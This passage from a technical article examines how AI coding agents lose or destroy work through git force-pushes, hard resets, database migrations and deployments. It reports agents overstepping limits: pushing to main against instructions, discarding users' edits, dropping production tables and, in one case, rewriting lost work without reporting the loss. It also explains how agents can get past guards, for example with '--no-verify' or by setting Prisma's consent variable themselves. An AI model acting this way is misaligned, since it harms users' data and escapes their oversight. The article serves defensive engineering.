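The server usually still has D as well. No branch leads to it any more, and Git's manual says that a clean-up command, `git gc`, would remove such commits from the remote. GitHub seems to keep them much longer. Brizinov found an overwritten commit that anyone could still open ten years later, as he reports in *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*. He infers that GitHub probably never deletes them, but a team shouldn't rely on that. Leaked passwords persist in the same way, and GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says they may remain readable in clones, forks, pull requests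 and cached pages.

Restoring D from GitHub requires its hash. Until 2023, users had to contact GitHub's support staff to see a repository's past pushes, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). Now anyone with read access can filter the activity page for force-pushes and compare the branch before and after each one, as GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* explains. The page shows the account that pushed, which for most local agents will be the developer's.

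*How to Undo a git push --force* (2021) demonstrates another way to recover commits overwritten by a force-push. GitHub's event record for a push contains the hash of the commit that the branch pointed to beforehand, and a single request can create a new branch at that commit. The post recommends saving the current state of the damaged branch before restoring the old one. This method doesn't require a local copy of the lost commits. In the forum thread *Recover commits deleted by force push*, a user who had overwritten two commits without ever fetching them recovered them with instructions from GitHub's support staff.

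This changes the rating of the force-push in the checkout example, which counted as hard to recover from on the assumption that only the colleague could push the fixes again. On GitHub, the developer could probably restore them without help, given write access and a reason to look. The reason may be harder to come by, because the agent would report on Friday that the branch had shipped, and the colleague might not notice the fixes were missing until a customer hit one of the bugs again.

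### Mass deletion without force

The Karakun developer's main story shows how much damage an agent can do with ordinary pushes. The developer asked Claude Code to write a script to clean up a build configuration file, but the script had a bug that produced an invalid file. The agent wrote a test that imported the script, which ran in full whenever it was imported. The test therefore cloned two real repositories, broke the configuration file in each, committed the result and pushed it to both main branches.

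The agent noticed the problem when a build failed, and tried to revert the two commits. It was working in shallow clones, which contained only the latest commit. In a full clone, Git would have compared the bad commit with the one before it and reversed a small edit. Without the earlier commit, Git treated the bad one as having created every file in the project, so reversing it meant deleting every file. The agent had used an option that pauses before committing, but it committed and pushed without inspecting the changes. The pushes deleted 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other.

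Git accepted all of this because each new commit built on the one before it. For the same reason, the history still contained every file, and the agent restored both repositories from full clones before telling the developer what had happened. One of the pushes started a deployment of the live site, but the build failed and the previous version stayed up, which the developer calls "pure luck".

The damage was far larger than the loss of commit D, but much easier to notice and repair. GitHub's default branch protection rule, which blocks only force-pushes and branch deletion, would have allowed every one of these pushes. The developer had deliberately left the branches unprotected because they belonged to personal projects. The developer believed that requiring pull requests with automated tests would have stopped both the broken file and the deletions, because neither would have passed the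 tests. The requirement would have had to apply to the developer's own account, which the agent was using.

The developer has since written a pre-push hook, a script that Git runs before a push. Claude Code and Codex set an environment variable for every command they run, and any program launched by that command inherits it. If the hook finds this variable, it blocks any push that would go to the main branch or discard commits that the local branch never contained. It also catches such pushes when they come from inside a script, which a filter that reads only the agent's commands would miss. An agent can still get around the hook by adding `--no-verify` or removing the variable.

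A written instruction to use pull requests was less reliable than the hook. When the developer told the agent that production was down and the team was blocked, it pushed a fix straight to the main branch in two of seven runs, despite the instruction. Both fixes were correct. With the hook in place, the agent put its fix on a separate branch and waited for approval in all six runs of the same emergency.

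## Hard resets and uncommitted work

A guard on pushes can't protect uncommitted work. In the checkout example, the agent discarded the developer's half-finished edit with a hard reset before it tried to push anything. This loss is nearly the opposite of one caused by a force-push, in that perhaps only the developer would miss the edit, but no colleague or server had a copy because it had never left the working directory.

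### What a reset changes

`git reset` can change the commit that the current branch points to, the staging area, and the files. Suppose the branch is at commit C and someone runs `git reset --hard B`. According to Git's manual, the command has these effects:

- Git saves the branch's old position, C, under the name `ORIG_HEAD`.
- The branch now points to B.
- The staging area matches B, so nothing remains staged.
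- Git overwrites the files with their versions from B and removes tracked files that B doesn't contain.

If `git reset --hard` is run without a commit, Git uses the one the branch is already on. The agent in the checkout example ran it this way, so the branch still pointed to the same commit afterward.

The other common variants leave more alone.

| Variant | Branch | Staging area | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
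| `--soft` | Moves | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `--mixed` (the default) | Moves | Matches the target | Unchanged |
| `--keep` | Moves, or Git refuses | Matches the target | Only files that differ between the two commits change |
| `--hard` | Moves | Matches the target | All tracked files match the target |

Adam Johnson's blog post *Git* compares `git reset --hard` and `git reset --keep` using a repository of drawings. The latest commit changed `cloud.svg`, and `rainbow.svg` has uncommitted changes. Both options undo the commit, but `--hard` also discards the changes to `rainbow.svg`, while `--keep` preserves them. If the uncommitted changes had been in `cloud.svg`, `--keep` would have aborted.

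Johnson recommends `--keep` over `--hard`, and it is the better command for an agent dropping a bad commit. But it would not have solved the agent's problem in the checkout example. Without a commit argument, `git reset --keep` leaves the edit in place, so Git would have continued to block the update.

If a file is partly staged, even `--keep` and `--mixed` drop the staged version and keep the newer one in the folder. A fifth variant, `--merge`, is meant for backing out of a failed merge. It can discard staged changes while keeping unstaged ones, so staging an edit does not reliably protect it.

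### Other commands that discard unsaved work

A guard that checks only for hard resets would miss several commands that do similar damage. `git restore <file>` and its older equivalent, `git checkout -- <file>`, replace the file with its staged version, or with the last committed version if nothing is staged. `git clean` deletes untracked files, and with the `-x` option it also deletes files that Git is configured to ignore, often including `.env`. `git stash drop` deletes a stash, which is a set of uncommitted changes set aside for later.

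In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes editing tracked files, giving the agent the output of `git status`, and telling it not to commit some of them. The agent then ran `git restore` on one of the files, a bibliography, which removed several new entries. The user could not find them in Git or in Cursor's own history.

The agent may have meant only to keep the file out of the next commit. `git restore --staged` does that without changing the file's contents, but `git restore` alone erases the edits. This is one user's account, but Cursor called the behavior a known issue and confirmed from a screenshot that the agent had run the command. Another forum member doubted that it was a bug, because the command had executed successfully. But when the command succeeds, neither the agent nor its software gets an error message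 that might prompt a second look.

### What Git can bring back

How much a developer can recover depends on how far the work had got towards a commit.

| Discarded work | What may remain in Git |
|---|---|
| Commits | Reflog entries, by default for 30 days once the branch no longer leads to the commits |
| A dropped stash | Commits that no name points to, until Git cleans them up |
| Staged content | Sometimes a loose object without a file name, until Git cleans it up |
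| Unstaged edits | Nothing |
| Untracked files | Nothing |

Git keeps a reflog for each branch and another for `HEAD`, the commit the developer is currently working from. `HEAD@{2}` means the commit that was current two moves ago. Entries last 90 days by default, according to ManKier's copy of the *git-reflog* manual page. The limit is 30 days for entries whose commits are no longer reachable from the branch's current tip, as is usually the case after a reset removes them.

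Users can change both periods. `git reflog drop --all` deletes the records immediately, so an agent that runs it while cleaning up a repository could remove the means of recovering from its own mistakes. A fresh clone doesn't help, because Git doesn't transfer reflogs between repositories.

`git reset --hard ORIG_HEAD` can restore lost commits, but it is another hard reset and discards any edits made since the first one. Creating a new branch at the old commit, for example with `git branch rescue ORIG_HEAD`, is safer because it does not change the files.

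The reflog can't restore an edit that was never committed. Staged work has a slightly better chance because `git add` immediately copies a file's content into Git's database. In *Experience with Recovering From User Error (And suggestions for improvements)*, Ronacher (2015) told Git's mailing list that he ran a hard reset in the wrong terminal window. Git's checking tool, `git fsck`, can find objects that nothing refers to, but it gave no timestamps. He recovered his staged changes by searching the object files directly, sorting them by time, and looking through the recent ones one at a time.

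Ronacher called the process painful, and it recovers only what the developer last staged. If someone stages a file at noon and works on it until five, the afternoon's edits are not in the database.

### Checking the folder before a reset

With no commit named, `git reset --hard` has nothing to discard in a folder without uncommitted changes, but it can destroy a day's work in a folder that has them. A guard therefore needs to check the folder as well as the command. If the command names an older commit, the branch also loses its newer commits, but the reflog still lists them.

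According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission classifier now receives the repository's current `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work. Anthropic added this and other context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier can now, in principle, distinguish a reset that discards nothing from one that deletes hours of edits. Anthropic gives no separate figures for how well this works.

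The status output lists changed files but doesn't show who changed them or how long the work took. A modified `checkout.js` looks the same whether the agent wrote the change a minute ago or the developer spent all week on it. The classifier would have to infer this from the conversation, where edits the developer made by hand may never appear.

`git status` also normally leaves out ignored files, and Git's manual warns that a hard reset may overwrite untracked files. Suppose a team committed its `.env` file, then later removed it from Git and added it to the ignore list. Resetting to an old commit that contains the file could replace the current passwords with old ones, even though `git status` had shown nothing to lose.

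The severity of such a loss is also hard to judge. When Anthropic graded harm in real Claude Code sessions, a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0, the lowest grade. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Discarding a week of uncommitted edits is local but irreversible, so it presumably belongs between 0 and 7, depending on what was in the files.

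### Git has no hook for resets

Git has no hook that runs before a reset, so a hook script cannot check for unsaved work at that point. The manual page *githooks(5)* lists hooks that run before a commit, a rebase and a push, but none that runs before a reset. Ronacher complained in 2015 that there was no good way to hook into the command, and a later copy of Git's hooks manual still lists no pre-reset hook. hoop.dev's *How to Prevent Disaster with Git Reset Opt-Out Mechanisms* recommends running such a check before every reset, and wrongly asserts that Git's hooks directory can hold "pre-reset scripts". Git would never run a script named `pre-reset`, so a developer who installed one might believe the folder was protected.

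Two existing Git hooks come close to protecting uncommitted work from a hard reset. `reference-transaction` runs whenever a Git command updates a branch or another reference, and can stop the update. But it receives only the reference's name and its old and new values, so it would have to check the folder for uncommitted changes. The manual also doesn't guarantee that it runs before a reset overwrites the files. The other hook, `post-index-change`, runs when Git writes the staging area, and one of its inputs indicates whether the files have already changed, but by then it is too late to save them.

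Git 2.54, released in April 2026, lets users define hooks in Git's configuration and list the ones that apply to an event, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026). Listing them makes it easier to check which protective hooks are installed. But an agent that can edit the configuration can also disable a hook by changing one setting.

The check therefore has to run outside Git, usually in the agent's own software. Cursor has a hook called `beforeShellExecution`, which runs before a shell command even when the user has allowed the agent to run commands without asking. The hook can block hard resets, `git clean` and similar commands.

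### Making a copy before the agent starts

Blocking commands is less important if another copy of the work exists. A second user report on Cursor's forum, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, describes what can happen without one. In mid-2026, a user asked an agent to do a large refactoring (a reorganisation of existing code) in a folder full of uncommitted changes. The plan included an instruction not to stop until every task was finished.

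The agent started several subagents in the same folder, and they overwrote each other's edits. According to the user, the agent tried to recover with hard resets or a clean-up like `git clean`, which wiped out earlier uncommitted work and project rule files for AI tools that had never been committed. The agent then began rewriting the lost work without stopping to report the loss. The user's report is vague about exactly which commands ran, but Cursor accepted the general explanation in its reply and said it had seen the problem before.

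Git's manual gives `git commit -a -m "snapshot WIP"` as a simple way to take a snapshot. Later, `git reset --soft HEAD^` removes that commit from the branch but leaves the files as they were, and a plain `git reset` unstages the changes. The `-a` option covers only tracked files, so it would have missed the rule files in the Cursor report. Running `git add -A` first also includes new files, except those Git ignores.

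In the checkout example, a snapshot commit on the branch itself could have led the agent to push and deploy the half-finished edit, because the developer had told it to ship the branch. It is safer to keep the snapshot on a separate branch that the agent has no reason to push. Stashing the edit before the update would also have given the agent a clean folder, but the agent would then have needed to restore the edit or tell the developer where it was.

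Ronacher wanted Git to make a backup commit automatically before every hard reset. He noted that GitHub's Windows program already seemed to make hidden backup commits at regular intervals. Git's reset still saves only the branch's old position, so users or the agent's software have to make the backup. A script can use `git stash create`, which records changes to tracked files as a commit without altering the folder, but the script also has to save the commit's hash.

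Giving an agent its own worktree avoids much of the problem. `git worktree add` creates another working folder with its own files and staging area, connected to the same repository. The agent starts from committed code, and a hard reset in its folder doesn't touch the developer's uncommitted edits. Cursor recommended in its reply using one worktree per task for parallel work, which would have kept the subagents from overwriting each other's files.

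The worktrees still share branches and stashes, so an agent in one can drop a stash that the developer made in another. Ignored files such as `.env` don't appear in a new worktree, so someone has to copy or recreate them. The agent can also run commands in the developer's folder unless a sandbox prevents it.

Editor history is a last resort. Cursor's checkpoints, like Claude Code's, don't cover the effects of terminal commands. The reply to the second report instead suggested the editor's Timeline view, which keeps snapshots of files outside Git, as the best chance of recovering the rule files. For files deleted by `git clean`, it suggested the backup features in Windows. Neither helps if it was off or never saved the version the user wants. Vendors can also train agents to leave users' edits alone, but a separate copy protects the work when that training fails.

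### When the agent gets the blame

In late March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was silently deleting uncommitted changes every ten minutes. Each time, something fetched the latest version of the project and ran a hard reset to the remote's main branch. The next day, Bob (2026) repeated the accusation as fact in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*.

The evidence looked strong. The reflog had more than 95 entries at ten-minute intervals, and when the user changed a tracked file and waited, the change disappeared on schedule. A process monitor found no separate Git program running at those moments, so Claude Code seemed to be doing the resets internally.

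The resets did happen, but the user later traced them to a tool they had built and were running locally for testing, not to Claude Code. The tool was configured to use the user's working directory, and it ran a hard reset there every time it checked the remote for changes.

The reflog could show when the branch was reset and to which commit, but not which program reset it. The process monitor was also weak evidence, because it checked only every tenth of a second, and a Git command can start and finish between checks. Closing Claude Code for twenty minutes would have been a better test, since the resets would have continued without it. Logging every Git call and the program that made it could also have identified the tool, if the tool used the ordinary Git command.

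Some of Bob's advice is sound whatever caused the resets. A program that keeps a folder up to date can use `git merge --ff-only`, which updates the branch only if no commits would be lost. But Bob was wrong to suggest that the resets had no effect on people who commit often. Resetting to the remote's main branch also removes local commits that the developer hasn't pushed, although the developer can usually recover them from the reflog.

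A confirmation prompt in Claude Code would not have stopped any of these resets, because the commands never went through the agent. Committing the changes, or keeping a copy outside the folder that the tool was resetting, would have made them recoverable.

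## Schema migrations and dry runs

Copying the project folder before an agent starts does not back up the customer database, which usually runs on another machine and changes all day. The agent in the checkout example ran a schema migration on that database, and agents now do a lot of this kind of work. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create 60% of the new databases at Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases.

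### Migrations, pushes and resets

A migration is usually a short file of SQL, the language used to send commands to most databases. A team keeps its migrations in order in the project folder, and the migration tool records in the database which ones have run, so the next run applies only the new ones.

The risk depends on the statements in the file:

- An additive change creates a table or column and leaves existing data alone.
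- A destructive change removes a table or column, or shrinks a column so that some values no longer fit.
- A data-rewriting change keeps the structure and edits the rows, for example by converting prices from dollars to cents.

The risk of changes that rewrite data is easy to underestimate because they leave the schema's tables and columns intact. If a script that converts prices from dollars to cents runs twice, a $20 item will cost $2,000.

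Prisma is a popular database toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Version 8 marks every operation in a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on the company's blog. A reviewer or a script can then pick out the destructive operations without reading the SQL.

A schema push compares the schema in the code with the database and changes the database to match, without using a migration file. Prisma intends its push command, `prisma db push`, for development, and Madden warns that such commands delete any data that no longer fits the schema. The tool generates the statements when it runs, so nobody can review them in a file beforehand. The same command might add one column to a test database but drop three from production, if production has columns that the developer's branch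 lacks.

According to Prisma's reference page, `prisma migrate reset` drops the database, creates a new one with the same name and applies all the migrations, so the tables come back without the rows that people had added. This is routine on a laptop with sample data. But older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever a database got into a state they couldn't handle, as Madden acknowledges, and some people and agents followed the suggestion on databases that mattered.

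### Lost data, locked tables and mismatched code

A migration can lose data even when nobody meant to delete anything. Suppose a developer renames a column in the code's schema from `addr` to `delivery_address` and uses a tool to generate the migration. The tool detects that one column is gone and another is new, which many tools can't distinguish from dropping a column and adding an unrelated one. The generated script then drops `addr` and deletes every customer's address, which a rename statement would have kept.

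A migration can also take a site down without losing any data. Databases use locks to keep one command from changing a table while another is using it. Most PostgreSQL commands take the locks they need automatically, as PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* explains. An ordinary read takes the weakest table lock, which conflicts only with the strongest, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE. Most forms of `ALTER TABLE`, the statement that changes a table's structure, take the strongest lock, so nobody else can read or write the table until the change finishes.

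Even a fast migration that loses no data can break a site, because the code has to match the schema. The agent in the checkout example dropped the column before it deployed the new page, so the old page failed until the deployment finished. If the deployment had failed, customers would have kept getting errors.

### What a down migration brings back

Many tools let developers pair a migration with a down migration, a second script meant to reverse it. If the migration drops the column `gift_note`, the down migration adds `gift_note` again. Every row then has an empty note, because the script contains the column's name and type but not the messages customers wrote. The rollback can still look successful, because application code that uses the column runs again.

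To make the drop reversible, the migration would have to copy the values first, for instance into a separate table that pairs each order number with its note. The down migration could then put them back.

A down migration can also destroy later work, like the dropped table in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, because reversing the addition of a column drops it. If a team added a `gift_note` column on Monday and an agent rolls the migration back on Thursday, the agent deletes three days of customers' messages.

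Undoing a change is much easier before the database has committed it. A transaction groups statements so that either all of them take effect or none do, and PostgreSQL allows most schema changes inside one. Suppose a migration adds a column and then tries to make the phone number required, but the second step fails because 12 old customers have no phone number. If both statements are in one transaction, PostgreSQL also removes the new column.

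MySQL can't roll back schema statements. According to its manual, a schema statement commits any open transaction before it runs. In the phone number example, the new column stays and the migration is half applied. Oracle's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* advises developers not to put such statements in a transaction, because a later `ROLLBACK` can't undo all of it. MySQL does make many schema statements atomic, so that a crash doesn't leave one of them half done, but this protects each statement separately, not the migration as a whole.

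PostgreSQL users don't always get the benefit of transactional migrations either. According to Prisma, its migration tool did not wrap migrations in a transaction by default in 2022, so developers had to add `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` to the migration file. An agent that encounters a half-applied or conflicting migration may try to start over. Sundarani (2026) writes in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* that more than one developer has watched an agent conclude that a reset was the cleanest fix.

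### Renaming a column on a live table

Suppose the online shop's `orders` table has 40 million rows, and the site sends it 200 queries a second through a pool of 100 database connections. An agent has to rename the column `addr` to `delivery_address`. PostgreSQL can do this with one statement in a few milliseconds, because it changes the column's recorded name without rewriting the rows.

The agent runs the rename statement while the finance team's sales report is reading the table. The report will run for another 45 seconds, and the rename must wait for it to end before getting an exclusive lock. New queries would not conflict with the report, but they do conflict with the rename, so PostgreSQL makes them queue behind it. After half a second, all 100 connections are waiting. Pages that never use the orders table now fail too, because no connection is free. About 9,000 queries arrive during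 the 45 seconds and either wait or fail. Then the report ends, the rename runs and the queue clears.

But the servers are still running code that queries `addr`. If the new version rolls out steadily over four minutes, roughly half of the 48,000 queries the site sends in that time come from old code and fail. Deploying the new code before the rename doesn't help, because it then fails until the rename has run.

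A lock timeout limits how long other queries wait behind the rename. After `SET lock_timeout = '2s'`, if the rename can't get the lock within two seconds, it fails, the waiting queries go ahead, and the agent can try again when the report has finished. The old code still needs a column called `addr`, so developers usually keep both columns for a while, a method called expand and contract.

| Step | What happens | How to go back |
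|---|---|---|
| Add | A migration adds an empty `delivery_address` column | Drop the new column |
| Write both | New code writes to both columns and reads `addr` | Deploy the previous version |
| Copy | A script fills the new column for existing orders | Stop the script |
| Switch | New code reads `delivery_address` and still writes to both | Deploy the previous version |
| Drop later | After a release that ignores `addr`, a migration removes it | Restore from a backup |

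The copying script handles 10,000 rows at a time. Each batch takes half a second, followed by a half-second pause so that other work can run, so the 4,000 batches take about 67 minutes. A single `UPDATE` at the same speed would finish in 33 minutes, but PostgreSQL would keep every changed row locked until the end. A customer correcting an address could wait half an hour, although reads would continue normally.

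The copying has to wait until every server writes to both columns. Otherwise a customer could change an address just after the script had copied the old one, and after the switch the parcel would go to the old address. Before the switch, a query can count the orders in which the two columns differ, which should be zero. Adding and dropping a column also briefly require the exclusive lock, so both steps should have a lock timeout.

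Norman (2022), in *Improving Prisma Migrate DX with two new commands*, recommends small, non-breaking migrations as the only approach that works at a large scale. Here, that takes three deployments and probably a week or two of waiting, which doesn't suit an instruction on Friday afternoon to ship a branch. An agent could still add the new column and drop the old one later, since an unused column does little harm.

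### Four kinds of dry run

A dry run shows what an operation would do without carrying it out on the real target. Developers use at least four kinds of dry run for migrations, and a migration that passes any one of them can still take the site down.

| Dry run | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the SQL | Statements nobody intended, such as a drop in place of a rename | Whether existing rows fit, and how long the change takes |
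| Comparing schemas | Manual changes and missing migrations | Changes to rows, and often views and triggers |
| Running in a transaction, then rolling back | Failures caused by real rows, and the running time | Application code that no longer matches |
| Rehearsing on a copy | Failures in the migration and in the project's tests | Live traffic, and any data the copy lacks |

Printing a migration's SQL takes little effort, and programs can help review it. Pkg Stats' *prisma-strong-migrations* describes a checker that looks for dangerous operations in Prisma migrations for PostgreSQL. But printing the SQL helps only if a person or program reviews it before it runs. One example on Prisma's page for its comparison command, `prisma migrate diff`, sends the SQL directly to the command that executes it.

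Schema comparisons have gaps that depend on the tool. Prisma's doesn't show differences in views or triggers, and Atlas, another migration tool, includes them only for paying users, according to Atlas' *Database Schema Diff*. A trigger is a small program that the database runs when a row changes. If a trigger refers to `addr` by name, the comparison can show a clean rename even though the next order will fail.

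Running the migration in a transaction and then rolling it back would catch the 12 customers without phone numbers, because it runs on the real data. It also takes real locks and holds them until the rollback, so a dry run at midday can stall the site as badly as the migration would. Some statements can't run inside a transaction, such as the PostgreSQL command that builds an index without blocking writes. And if the migration file contains its own `COMMIT`, as a file that follows Prisma's 2022 advice would, the database makes the changes permanent at that line.

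On MySQL, it is dangerous for an agent to test a schema change by running it in a transaction and rolling it back, because the first schema statement commits automatically. If the agent tested `DROP COLUMN` this way, the rollback would not restore the column, and the agent could then report that it had only tested the drop.

Rehearsing on a copy is the most thorough method when the copy closely matches production. Sundarani suggests requiring the agent to create a throwaway database, apply the full migration history, run the tests, and propose the migration only if everything passes. Sundarani also points out that an empty database can't reveal failures that depend on data, so a person still has to read the SQL with the production data in mind. claudecode-lab's *Claude Code Database Migration Guide for Production Teams* warns that a migration that passes on a tiny local database may hold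 a lock for far too long on a table with millions of rows.

A full copy of production avoids both problems, but it puts customers' data in another place. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that will duplicate the production database, try the migration there, and let teams know "with certainty" whether it is safe to deploy. A trial on a copy can't give that certainty, because the copy has no live traffic and the migration never has to wait for a long query, such as a sales report, to finish. A trial run in an agent's sandbox has the same limitation.

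### How a comparison dropped 22 tables

In July 2026, a coding agent destroyed a personal website's live database by running a command that should only have described a difference. A developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, to the production database. According to SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, the developer was reworking some of the site's pages and had allowed the agent to run commands and fix problems in the schema and the content. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address where the command expected that of a disposable shadow database. Prisma then dropped all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*.

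Prisma runs migrations in a scratch database, called the shadow database, to determine what they do. The migration files may contain any SQL, and Prisma's engine doesn't interpret SQL, so running them is the only way to find out, according to documentation of the engine on Mintlify. Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of a spare database. Prisma wipes that database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation.

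In this case the steps were roughly these:

1. The agent passed the production address in the option `--shadow-database-url`.
2. Prisma wiped that database to get a clean start.
3. Prisma replayed the project's migrations, which were out of date.

The replay rebuilt most of the tables without their contents. It did not recreate the tables for blog posts and API keys, because the old migrations had never included them. The site lost its user records, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

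People also make this mistake, and at least four customers of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, describe it on Railway's forum. azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, reports running the command and doesn't mention an agent. Railway replied that it couldn't restore the data. yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, describes a database wiped in May whose only backup was made after the wipe and was therefore empty.

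The other two reports show why the mistake is hard to catch. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps had passed the address as `$DATABASE_URL`, so anyone checking the command would have seen a variable name and not the production address. After the wipe that yousefnijim describes in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, all 37 tables still existed with the correct structure, so a schema comparison would have found nothing wrong.

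Madden argues that the tools, not the agents, are at fault for losses like these. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting its new version, but the forum reports support the argument. A command named `diff` shouldn't be able to empty a database, and Prisma could have refused to wipe a supposed scratch database that held real user records. But the agent shares the blame, because Prisma's documentation warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data, and a careful developer would have checked what the option did before giving it a production address.

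Asking the developer to confirm the command would have helped only if the developer knew what a shadow database was. A read-only database account would have blocked Prisma's attempt to drop the tables even if nobody knew this, and the agent could still have inspected the schema. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) recommends that a separate service hold the production credential instead of the agent.

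Prisma 7 had already removed the `--shadow-database-url` option, so the project presumably used an older version. But version 7 still accepts a shadow database address in its configuration file, and a wrong address there does the same damage. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and plans a migration by comparing two recorded versions of the schema, without connecting to any database. Madden says npm, the usual installer for JavaScript packages, now installs version 8 by default, although Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* (2026) still lists a release candidate from November.

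Prisma 8 also records each database's schema version in that database, and will not run a migration that starts from a different version. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection address. It works only when the two databases have different versions. Staging and production often have the same version just before a release, so a migration meant for staging would run on production if the address were wrong.

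### Prisma's guard against resets by agents

Prisma already had a guard for agents when the Opus 5 case happened. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) announced that version 6.15.0 could detect when a coding agent was running it, and named Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. If one of these agents tries to run `prisma migrate reset --force`, which skips the usual confirmation prompt, Prisma blocks the command.

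According to Prisma's reference page, the error message contains instructions for the agent to explain what it was trying to do, warn that the command irreversibly destroys all data, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask for explicit consent. Once the user agrees, the agent sets the `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` environment variable and runs the command again.

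The user therefore has to agree to this particular reset after hearing what it will destroy, so blanket approval is not enough. But Prisma can't verify that this happened. It checks only whether the variable is set, and the agent can set it without asking anyone. Sundarani suggests rules that tell the agent never to approve the prompt itself, but concedes that a rules file is "prose, not enforcement".

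Madden makes a similar criticism of older tools, whose error messages often name the flag that skips the warning. One reads "Use --force to run this command without user interaction", and another recommends `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to get a command to succeed tends to do what the message suggests. Madden blames this for a case in which a request about one field ended with 87 dropped tables. The newer guard's message has some of the same weakness because it names the variable that bypasses the guard, but unlike the older messages, it also tells the agent to stop and ask first.

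Sundarani acknowledges that the guard fires whichever database the reset targets, even a throwaway one that the agent created for the task. Resetting such a database is harmless, and often it was created to be reset. If an agent does this 20 times a day, the developer may start approving resets without reading the explanation, or may set the consent variable permanently, which would also disable the guard for production. Prisma could avoid many of these prompts by checking whether the target is one of its own temporary databases, which expire after 72 hours.

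The safeguard probably wouldn't have been triggered in the Opus 5 case, because Prisma's page describes it only for forced resets, and the agent ran a comparison. It also doesn't stop an agent from running `DROP TABLE` in an ordinary database client.

Prisma 8 has no reset command. For development databases it offers `db update`. If a change would destroy data, `db update` stops and lists the operations responsible. The `-y` flag accepts only those operations, so it is narrower than the old `--force`. But an agent that adds `-y` on the first attempt would presumably accept the list before anyone has read it.

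Keeping the agent away from production data works even when a safeguard fails to recognize a destructive command. Replit's coding agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze in July 2025, and the company responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent told the user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

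## Deployments and staged rollouts

Keeping an agent away from production data protects customers' records, but customers also depend on the code that runs the site. In the checkout example, the agent's last command released a new page to them on a Friday afternoon, after the developer had left. A team can usually restore an old version within minutes. Until then, the harm from the new version depends largely on how many customers get it at once.

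### Merging, deploying and releasing

"Shipping" can mean merging, which changes only the project's history; deploying, which changes the version of the software that is running; or releasing, which makes a feature available to users.

A team can deploy a feature without releasing it by using a feature flag, a setting that the code checks while it runs. The shop could deploy the new checkout page with its flag off, turn it on for staff on Monday, and turn it off in seconds if orders start to fail. An agent told on Friday to ship the branch could deploy it this way and leave the release to the developer. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that a flag helps only if developers built it in beforehand. Adding one during an outage takes another deployment.

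Merging and deploying often happen together. Many teams have a pipeline, a series of automated steps that build, test and deploy the code. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* (2022) advises teams to have the pipeline start when someone commits a change. If the pipeline watches the main branch, `git push origin main` deploys to production, even though the command doesn't refer to deployment. The Karakun developer's agent triggered a deployment of a live site this way while trying to undo its own mistake.

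A guard can easily miss such a deployment. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed pushing directly to main among the actions the classifier blocks. According to Anthropic's current configuration guide, auto mode allows pushes to the default branch, so a push to `main` can go through even if it publishes the site. A company can describe its deployment targets to the classifier, but that entry is empty by default.

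In June 2026 the hosting company Vercel said that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. As paddo notes, that figure includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site for checking a change. Agents create many previews, so their share of production deployments may be much lower.

### Infrastructure plans

A deployment normally replaces a program and leaves the servers, networks and databases around it unchanged. Teams often change those with a separate tool such as Terraform. Developers describe the infrastructure they want in text files. The command `terraform plan` then lists the changes needed to match the files, and `terraform apply` makes them.

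A Terraform plan is a dry run, and it is worth reading carefully because a one-line edit can delete a whole database. Terraform can't change some settings on an existing resource, so it deletes the resource and creates a new one. The encryption setting of an Amazon RDS database is one example. If an agent changes only that line, the plan ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Terraform would destroy the database that holds the customers' records and create an empty one.

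By default, `terraform apply` shows a fresh plan and waits for the user to type "yes". The option `-auto-approve` skips this prompt, and an agent has a reason to add it because the command would otherwise wait for an answer. It is safer to save the plan to a file, have a person read it, and then apply that file. Terraform then attempts only the changes in the file, and it rejects the file if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made.

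Reading a plan carefully doesn't show whether the site will still work afterwards. Applying last week's files wouldn't bring back the lost rows, and neither would a down migration. Anthropic lets companies list resources that Claude Code may change or destroy only if the user has named the change.

### How a staged rollout works

Google assumes every release may contain bugs because new versions have caused so many outages, according to Hilton (2017) in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*. Some bugs appear only with real traffic, so a staged rollout gives the new version to a small share of users or machines first and expands only if measurements stay healthy.

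Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running reliable services, calls the rest of the service the control. For the checkout page, a rollout might go like this:

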